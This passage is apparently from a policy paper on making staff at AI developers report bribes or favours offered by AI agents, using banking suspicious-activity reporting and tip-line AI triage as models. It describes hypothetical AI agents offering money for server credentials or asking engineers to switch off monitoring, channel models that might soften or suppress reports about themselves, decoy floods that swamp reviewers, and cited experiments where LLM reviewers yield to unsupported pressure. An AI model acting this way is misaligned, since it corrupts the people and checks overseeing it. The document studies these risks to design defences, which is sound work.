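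The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts points out that US fines and reports rose steeply around the turn of the century, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutions can fall for many reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities. By contrast, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led banks to report more, and that the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible, since in Takáts's model a rising fine improves the reports at first and makes them worse only when it becomes too high. The Italian banks may not have reached that point.

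Crying wolf would also do less damage under an AI duty than in Takáts's model. Takáts assumes that a bank cannot put everything it knows about a customer into a short report, and that nobody can check afterwards how suspicious the transaction looked. The engineer, however, can forward the message itself, so a reviewer who reads "$20,000 for the credential" does not have to rely on her judgement that it was suspicious. Defensive reports would therefore waste the office's time, but the office could still pick out the real ones. And because the message still exists, the company can judge a failure to report by what she could see at the time rather than by what happened later.

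Takáts's model conflicts with the earlier recommendation to make reporting very easy so that an engineer who has refused an offer will bother to mention it. In the bank example, if a report cost $1 instead of $20, no fine would produce selective reports, because any fine large enough to make the bank check its transfers would also make reporting all of them cheaper than reporting selectively.

Charging employees a fee to report would discourage those who had refused an offer and gained nothing from it. A better solution is a short form that asks what benefit the sender offered and what the sender wanted in return. An employee with a real offer to report could answer both questions in a minute, but one reporting a scheduling agent's third reminder would have no benefit to describe, and might realise that no report was necessary.

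Making reports laborious would probably not reduce the number filed. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, whereas FinCEN had estimated 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Even if the institute's figure is too high, the work has not stopped banks from filing millions of reports.

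### Ways to reduce the work

The simplest way to reduce the number of reports is to require them in fewer cases. For banks, that usually means raising the dollar threshold. According to a FinCEN analysis that the GAO cites, doubling the thresholds would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, and automatic reports of large cash transactions by 65%. Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose intelligence.

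A minimum value would not work for AI offers because low-value offers matter too. A reporting trigger that requires both an outside benefit and a tie to a sensitive act should still remove most of the harmless cases. The drawback, similar to the one the agencies fear, is that the office would no longer hear about odd contacts that turn out to matter. Voluntary reports could recover some of these.

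Periodic summaries would help when the same agent keeps writing. Under FinCEN's optional timetable, a bank files its first report within 30 days of detecting something suspicious, then covers the next 90 days of continuing activity in one further report. The first report of an AI system's offer would have to come much sooner, because someone can cause damage with a stolen credential within an hour. The engineer could report the first offer the same day and list any repeats every three months. But if the agent increased its offer, threatened her or asked for something new, she should report that at once.

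Grouping reports saves the most time when one sender approaches many people. If the 100 daily reports under the loose rule came from 20 senders, and each group took half an hour, the work would fall from 50 hours to 10. The office should group reports by features such as the account, the payment address and the act requested, rather than by wording, because a language model can easily phrase the same offer in 100 ways. It should also keep each recipient's answers separate. Otherwise the office could miss one person who replied to an offer that 30 others ignored.

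Random sampling works badly for rare events. If the office read a random tenth of its reports under the loose rule, it would expect to see two of the 20 real ones in a year. A sample is more useful for checking reports that the office has already dismissed, though the check is weak. Suppose the office rereads 1,000 of 25,000 dismissed reports and finds no real offers. It can then be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the dismissed reports, or 75, were real. It could therefore have dismissed all 20 real offers it received that year and still have passed the check. Planting fake offers among the reports would be a better test, because the office would know how many it should find.

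For an office with few staff, it makes sense to narrow what triggers a report first, then group the reports that still arrive. Summaries are worth adding once repeated approaches become common.

### What automatic logs can replace

If an employer or an AI provider logs every exchange, nobody has to decide which ones to record. The company could stop asking staff to report strange but harmless behaviour in logged conversations, and look it up in the log if it later turned out to matter.

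The nearest equivalent in banking is the currency transaction report, which US banks must file on cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, suspicious or not. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed over ten years. That figure only roughly measures use, because an investigator may download thousands of reports and read none, or read the key details in search results without opening the report.

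Yet an estimated 96% of the agencies had used these reports within about three years, mainly to look up people they were already investigating. Few agencies could connect the reports with results such as convictions, and most thought they could have managed with other records. Still, the agencies' use of the reports suggests that an archive can be useful even if most of it is never read.

A log of AI exchanges would be most useful once a report had supplied something to search for. If an engineer reported a payment address, the office could search her colleagues' exchanges for it and find people who had received the same offer but not reported it. The office couldn't rely on a reporting duty to find these people, because the duty depends on their cooperation.

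Without such a lead, searching the log for offers is much harder. A scanner that wrongly flagged one exchange in 1,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms a day at the example company, ten times as many as the loose rule. The simple screening rules tried on RentAHuman postings wrongly flagged one of about 250 harmless postings, and at that rate they would raise about 4,000 false alarms a day. Similarly, the 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed one report for every 25 alerts they reviewed. A more capable AI system might do better, but using one would bring other risks.

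Logs also leave out a good deal of what a duty to disclose is meant to catch:

| Approach | In the employer's log? | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The company's coding assistant offers the engineer a favour | Yes | – |
| An outside agent writes to her work email | Yes, if the company keeps its staff's email | – |
| An outside agent writes to her private account | No | Her report, or the log of the AI provider if the agent uses a commercial model |
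| An agent runs on its operator's own computers and phones her at home | No | Only her report |

The provider's log would record what an outside agent wrote, but the provider might not know that the recipient guards model weights. Even a complete record can be hard to interpret without the recipient. Suppose a supplier's agent offers to introduce an engineer to a good surgeon. In the log, this looks like ordinary kindness, but the engineer knows that her father needs an operation, that she has told nobody at work, and that on Friday she has to decide whether to approve the supplier's software.

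The duty to report a clear offer should still apply on monitored systems, though an employee could mark the place in the log instead of copying out the message. The employer should also limit who may search the log, since a record of every conversation is far more intrusive than a report about one offer. According to the GAO, US agencies that download FinCEN's data into their own systems must record who looks at it. An employer could do the same, and require a report or some other specific reason before anyone searches an employee's conversations.

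### Flooding the office on purpose

AI systems can also increase the number of reports. Butler expects AI agents that prepare suspicious activity reports to let a small team handle dozens of cases a week instead of a handful, and Richards predicts more reports but not necessarily better ones. Both have in mind banks that comply too eagerly, but an attacker could deliberately cause the same increase to hide one real approach or exhaust the people who might notice it.

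If the channel is open to the public, the attacker's agents can submit false reports. An office that invites voluntary reports from software maintainers and other outsiders should keep those in a separate queue, so that a flood of false reports does not delay reports from staff. Staff can use a channel that requires a login, which an outside agent could not use without stealing an account.

Requiring a login does not prevent a flood of reports if the attacker sends decoy offers to the staff, who then report them. Suppose all 5,000 people receive a decoy and 80% report it, as the duty requires. Reviewing those 4,000 honest reports one by one would take 2,000 hours. An office built for the loose rule, with 50 hours of reviewing time a day, would need 40 working days. An office built for the strict rule would be overwhelmed, because it normally has about half an hour of work a day. A narrow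 trigger would not reduce the number of reports, because every decoy meets it.

By grouping similar reports, the office could deal with a crude flood of decoy offers in an afternoon. A careful attacker could vary the wording, accounts and payment addresses, and have different decoys ask for different acts. The office would then do better to sort reports by who received the offer. If 12 people hold the credential that opens the servers, the office can read their reports first, which takes six hours at most. Varying the messages would not change this order, and the attacker cannot change who holds the credential.

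Limiting how many reports one person may file would be a mistake, because an attacker could use up a target's allowance with decoy offers before making the real one. Automatically freezing the next release after every report would also be risky, since anyone could then stop the company's work by sending offers to its staff. Automatically replacing a credential is safer because it causes little disruption, though an attacker could make it a nuisance by triggering it every hour.

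### When weak reports match

A report that means little by itself may become important when another resembles it. According to GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*, FinCEN examined 67,540 reports of suspected human smuggling from 2023 to 2025 and found that different kinds of institution had noticed different warning signs. Money transfer companies often could not verify any relationship between sender and recipient, while banks noticed, for example, customers who seemed to be splitting up cash transactions (Orrick, 2026). No single institution could have seen the whole pattern. The analysis describes suspected activity and does not show how much of it was smuggling.

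A match between reports can greatly raise the chance that an offer is real. A report under the loose rule has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of describing a real offer. Suppose a colleague's report from the same week names the same payment address. Suppose also that such a match would occur for half of real offers, because attackers tend to write to several people, but for only one in 10,000 harmless messages. The match is then 5,000 times as likely for a real offer as for a harmless message, which raises the odds from about 1,250 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of 80%.

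Matching reports depends on choosing features that harmless messages rarely share. If two people report the same supplier's newsletter, their reports will share a sender, link and wording even though the newsletter is harmless. An attacker could also create false matches by putting an innocent company's payment address in hundreds of decoy messages, or avoid real matches by using a new address for each target. A match should therefore lead to an investigation, but not count as proof against the address's owner.

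Matching also requires reports to share a few fields. The GAO found that banks struggled with some fields on the currency transaction form that law enforcement rarely used, and recommended removing fields of little use. For AI offers, the few details the engineer would already include in her report should be enough.

An attacker who wants model weights may write to one engineer at each of five companies, so that no company has two reports to compare. US law lets financial institutions share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. According to FinCEN, more than 7,200 had registered to do so by fiscal year 2025, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, 1.4% of the total, mentioned the arrangement. Frontier developers could begin with something smaller, such as a shared list of the accounts and payment addresses that appear in credible offers.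 The list would not need to name the employees who reported the offers, so a company could warn its competitors without identifying employees they might try to recruit.

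## Can a reporting channel that uses AI be trusted?

An office that has to sort, translate and compare many reports will want AI to help, and some large tip lines already use it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has run its online tips through a language model since May 2025. The model summarises each tip and recommends a category, and analysts see the summary before they read the details, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the US Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems. The department classes this use as "not high-impact".

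A duty to disclose AI inducements would have the engineer report an AI system through a channel where another AI system, or even the same one, affects how people see her report, a problem that ordinary tip lines don't have.

### From the engineer's draft to a decision

Suppose she wants to report this: "A sender who claimed to be our supplier's purchasing agent offered me $20,000 for the server credential. I refused the next day." AI could be involved at every stage between her first draft and the office's reply.

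She might ask the company's writing assistant to tidy her draft. If it changed "offered me $20,000 for the server credential" to "mentioned a possible payment", the report would no longer describe an inducement. The assistant might also tell her she doesn't need to report the message. Either way, it would have a copy of her report before the security office did.

The report could then get lost or arrive late. For example, a mail filter could mistake a forwarded bribe offer for spam and hold it back while the engineer assumes the office is already replacing the credential.

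If she had written in Korean, the office might read a machine translation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026), the FBI director claims that current models translate with 80% accuracy, so the bureau's linguists can concentrate on the other 20%. They can do that only if someone can tell which 20% is wrong.

Leaving a few words out of a summary can do damage. Omitting "claimed to be" turns the report into an accusation against a supplier that may have had nothing to do with the offer, and omitting "I refused" makes the engineer look like a suspect.

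Triage, the first sorting of reports by urgency and credibility, can delay a report or stop it from going further. The FBI has software that scores tips, and according to a Department of Justice AI inventory, the highest-priority tips go to the front of the queue for human review. FedScoop describes documents that mention mistakes the system can make. A score that only sets the order does limited harm if people eventually read everything. But if 100 reports arrive each day and the staff can read 80, the 20 with the lowest scores may never be read, even though nobody decided to dismiss them.

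Stored reports can expose the people who wrote them. In March 2026, hackers gave journalists and a non-profit archive more than 8.3 million records from P3 Global Intel, which handles tips for police forces, schools and the US military. Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack* found personal information about tipsters throughout the records, although the company had promised tipsters anonymity. The records also held names, addresses and Social Security numbers of people the tipsters had accused. P3's owner said at the time that it had not confirmed any access to sensitive information.

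Two US senators, Hassan and Banks (2026), later wrote to the owner that the leak undermined public trust in such platforms. They cited experts' concern that students would stop reporting if they weren't sure of anonymity. Neither account lists AI as a cause of the breach. But giving a model access to every report adds another system for the office to protect.

The last stage is the reply. An automatic message could tell the engineer that the office has replaced the credential when it hasn't, and she would then have no reason to follow up.

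### Which AI system reads the report?

The worst arrangement is a channel that uses the system the engineer is reporting. If the company's coding assistant offered her a favour for switching off monitoring, it should not help to draft, summarise or sort her report. This applies whether the assistant had a goal of its own or an outsider had hijacked it, because the same fault could affect how it handles the report. The form could have a field for the system involved, if she knows it, and a fixed rule could then send her report to a person before any model reads it.

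A separate copy of the assistant, or a related model from the same developer, might not know about the conversation. But it might share whatever tendency led to the offer and treat such offers as normal.

An independent model from another developer is a better choice, but the reported agent, which has an interest in the outcome, could still influence it. The office wants the engineer to forward the agent's original message as evidence, and the wording of that message could affect how the model summarises or scores it.

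The office could reduce this risk by giving the model only her short answers about what the sender offered and wanted. Simple software could pick out payment addresses for matching, and a person would read the original. But the model would then miss anything important that she left out.

The engineer often can't tell which system wrote to her, so the office often won't know which of these arrangements it has. It should assume the sender could be any widely used model, including its own.

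### How AI agents respond to pressure

Someone who wants a report closed might pressure the AI system that sorts it. The nearest evidence on how it would respond comes from auditing. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had language models act as a senior associate at an audit firm, checking the accounts of a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team's estimate was between $1.9 million and $2 million.

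Each model first gave its own estimate. It then received a message, containing no new evidence, that someone considered the estimate too high or too low. The objection came from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the manufacturer's chief financial officer (CFO).

Some messages added an inducement. The partner said the promotion round was near and the model was the front runner, or the CFO mentioned a job opening and praised the model's work. Other messages added an irrelevant remark of similar length, such as that a meeting had moved to Thursday. Wang tested eight models, some at more than one level of reasoning, for a total of 12 settings, and collected 9,050 responses to follow-up messages.

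An objection alone often changed the estimate. The partner's objections shifted the average in nine of the 12 settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's each shifted it in seven, though only three of the colleague's effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The CFO, who had a stake in the result, had much less influence. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not lower it in any trial.

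Adding an inducement did not increase yielding in any setting. Compared with the irrelevant remark, it reduced the average movement by 5.8% of the gap between the manufacturer's figure and the audit team's. It also made the models more likely to escalate a case to a superior (by 41 percentage points) and to name a threat to the auditor's independence, such as a conflict of interest (by 59 points). Nobody in the experiment threatened the models with harm, so the result does not apply to coercion.

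The finding is encouraging, but Wang's two inducements were hints rather than explicit offers, and both also praised the model. In the GPT-6, Opus and Sonnet settings, Wang could not separate the inducement's effect on the estimates from that of the praise.

The models also treated the two hints differently. Opus escalated 97% of cases with the job hint but only 19% of those with the promotion hint, and it never described the promotion as a threat to its independence. A reporting office would need to worry about favours from inside the company as well as outside it. The experiment's instructions defined escalation as raising the matter with the engagement manager or partner, but the partner was sometimes the one hinting. A model in a reporting channel should be able to escalate to somebody who isn't applying the pressure.

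Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that every AI agent they tested could get some AI reviewers to approve requests they would otherwise have rejected.

For a reporting office, an unsupported objection from an apparent colleague may therefore be more dangerous than an attempted bribe. A note that "the security manager considers this report trivial" would be much like the objections in Wang's experiment. When the GPT-6 models and Opus yielded, it was almost always towards the more cautious estimate. If they behaved similarly in triage, an objection might not make them close a genuine report but might make them escalate a false accusation. Most of the other models yielded in both directions.

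The results also suggest that changing the model gives limited protection. The partner's objection had some effect on models from all four families in the experiment. All three GPT-6 models yielded in the same direction, so replacing one with another would probably change little, but the three Claude models did not all behave alike. Wang also warns that two AI agents reviewing each other may agree out of deference, and that the record would then show only that they agreed.

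When models changed an estimate, they usually justified the new one by citing the facts of the case, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the objector. An office that kept only the final explanation would often have no record that someone had pushed for the change, so Wang recommends logging the whole exchange. Another proposal, which Wang has not tested, is to instruct the model to ask for evidence when a challenge is unsupported. The instruction should still allow the model to change its estimate, because most models in the same experiment rightly did so when given supporting documents.

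### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is for a person to read serious reports first, in the reporter's own words. To decide which reports are serious, the office should use facts that a model doesn't have to judge, such as whether the reporter holds a server credential or ticked a box saying that someone had asked for one.

Human reviewers also miss serious warnings. On 5 January 2018, a caller told the FBI that a teenager had threatened his mother with a rifle and wanted to kill people. The Washington Times (2018) reports that the operator found an earlier closed lead about him and consulted her supervisor, and that the matter was closed without going to a field office. On 14 February, the teenager killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to Pacific Standard, the operator later said that her supervisor had dismissed the call as having "no lead value",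 which the supervisor disputed.

The FBI responded to the Parkland warning by doubling the number of supervisors who review tips, but two people had already discussed that warning before the bureau closed it. A second reader adds more protection if they form a view before hearing the first reader's, and if the record names the person who made the decision. A second reading roughly doubles the reading time, so an office might reserve it for serious reports that the first reader wants to dismiss.

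Tamper-evident records make later changes visible. For each new entry, software computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from the text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If anyone alters an old report, its fingerprint no longer matches and neither do those that follow. Someone outside the office should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint so that nobody inside can quietly replace the whole record. This costs little to run, but it makes corrections and deletions harder, which matters when a report contains private information. The office can keep the report separately and put only its fingerprint in the permanent record. These methods can't detect a report that was never entered or one that was already wrong when it was entered.

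A receipt can reveal both problems. It would show the engineer when her report arrived and the exact text the office stored, so she could spot any change. If no receipt came, she would know to try again. She should also be able to check later whether a person had opened the report, preferably without using her work computer.

Receipts create another record that can leak. P3 gave tipsters an ID number and password for checking on their tips, and Straight Arrow News found some of these in plain text in the stolen data. Offices are also limited in what they can disclose. The Australian Government says its National Security Hotline cannot tell callers the status or outcome of a report. A receipt could confirm only that a person has read the report, which would usually reveal nothing about an investigation.

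An office can also plant invented reports to test the channel. If a channel loses one genuine report in ten, 20 planted reports have an 88% chance of revealing at least one loss. The office could send them in pairs that are identical except for the AI system accused. If the channel's model dismissed more of the reports about itself or related models, the office would have evidence of bias, which a single report could not provide.

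Planted reports are gentler than fake offers to employees because they tempt nobody. But they take up readers' time, and the readers or the model might learn to recognise them. They also don't measure whether staff trust the channel enough to use it. JD Supra quotes guidance in which US prosecutors ask whether a company has publicised its reporting hotline, whether anyone has used it, and whether the company tests it with employees. Besides planting reports, an office could use a short anonymous survey to ask staff whether they trust the channel.

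### Re-reading a share of the dismissed reports

Checking a random sample of dismissed reports can catch failures that the planted reports don't imitate. Suppose a faulty or compromised channel wrongly dismisses 50 genuine reports, and people re-read a random 2% of all dismissals. Each genuine report has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 50 are left out is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance that the sample includes at least one is therefore about 64%.

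The result depends heavily on how many reports the channel has suppressed and how many people re-read:

| Genuine reports suppressed | 2% re-read | 5% re-read | 10% re-read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 88% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% | More than 99% |

These figures assume that the sample is random and that readers always recognise a genuine report. If they recognise only half, the 64% falls to about 40%. Finding a genuine report doesn't prove that anybody suppressed it deliberately, since an honest model or a tired person could have missed it by mistake, but it should lead the office to re-read many more.

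The example company with the loose reporting rule received about 25,000 reports a year. Re-reading 2% of them would take roughly 250 hours, and re-reading 10% would take 1,250. The larger sample might be worth the extra time, because only 20 reports a year were genuine, and a 2% sample would probably include none of them even if the model had wrongly dismissed all 20. It would take less time to re-read every dismissed report from the few people who hold the most valuable credentials, and a small random share of the rest. The model that dismissed the reports must have no influence over which ones people re-read.

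The FBI has tried something similar. In fiscal year 2017, it reviewed counterterrorism assessments it had closed between 2014 and 2016 and found deficiencies in the quality and completeness of 6% of them, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. A deficient assessment does not necessarily mean that the FBI missed a threat. The Inspector General also criticised how the FBI carried out the review. Re-reading is of little use unless someone acts on the findings, and the Inspector General found that field offices kept producing substandard assessments after a 2016 internal report recommended improvements.

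### A path that avoids the employer

All these safeguards could fail together if one company runs the whole channel, so the engineer also needs a way to report that doesn't use her employer's systems. A working example is NITRO, an online portal that Australia's security service, ASIO, set up in early 2022 for people without security clearances, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *ASIO’s NITRO portal*. The Office of National Intelligence calls NITRO a contact reporting portal, and ASIO has promoted it to people who work in the defence industry.

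The form asks where the reporter works, what happened, when and where it happened, who was involved, and how to contact the reporter. An offer from an AI agent would fit most of these fields. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), people without clearances can also phone the National Security Hotline. This option would help an engineer who no longer trusts her computer.

A duty to disclose AI inducements should change two features of this model. One is that ASIO wants people to try their own security manager first. If the manager's software loses or alters a report, the engineer may wrongly believe her concern is resolved and never use the portal. The Department of Defence also tells clearance holders to report through their security manager, so the people with the most sensitive access have the least direct route. Anyone under the duty should be free to use the outside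 channel first, and doing so should satisfy the duty.

The other feature is the portal's purpose, which is to counter espionage, foreign interference and insider threats. If the AI agent acted for nobody, ASIO might reasonably conclude that there was no foreign service to investigate. An outside office for AI offers would need authority to accept reports even when nobody knows who is behind an offer, and staff who can deal with an AI developer. If the engineer's report accused her own company's model, the right to report outside the company would also support whatever protection whistleblower law gives her.

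A second reporting channel outside the employer costs money and creates another database to protect. P3, also an outside channel, could record tipsters' internet addresses if a client turned that feature on. The outside office may also use AI, perhaps the same model the employer uses, so it should have to disclose which AI systems process the reports it receives.

Reporting to the outside office also risks delay, because the office can't replace the engineer's credential. It would need to warn a named person at the company quickly, but wouldn't necessarily have to say who had reported the offer. Only 12 people hold the credential, so withholding her name might not hide her identity for long.

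### Can people read everything?

The FBI was receiving about 4,000 tips by phone and email on a typical day in 2024, and had just passed 7,000 in a single day, according to The Washington Times (2024). At half an hour each, 4,000 tips would occupy 250 people for a full working day. Patel, the FBI director, told an interviewer that humans alone "would never sift through them all", and claimed that AI triage had helped to stop a school massacre in North Carolina. This is his own account of his agency, but the arithmetic supports the general point that an office with that many tips can't give each one a careful human reading without a very large staff.

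A single employer with a narrow duty has a much easier task. Under the strict rule in the earlier example, its office would receive about one report a day. AI triage would save almost no work and could cause a genuine report to be lost. The company should therefore start with human readers and use ordinary software to find matching accounts and payment addresses.

Under the loose rule, with its 100 reports a day, AI could reasonably help by grouping similar reports, suggesting the order in which to review them, and placing a translation beside the original. It should not be able to dismiss a report or hide the original text. With those limits, most of its mistakes would delay reports rather than lose them.

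To limit the delay, the office could move any report left unread for, say, one working day to the front of the queue, whatever its score. On busy days, people would then read some unimportant reports while more promising ones waited. During a deliberate flood, the office would have to suspend the limit for everyone except the holders of its most valuable credentials. If reports kept reaching the limit on ordinary days, the office would need more readers or a narrower rule.
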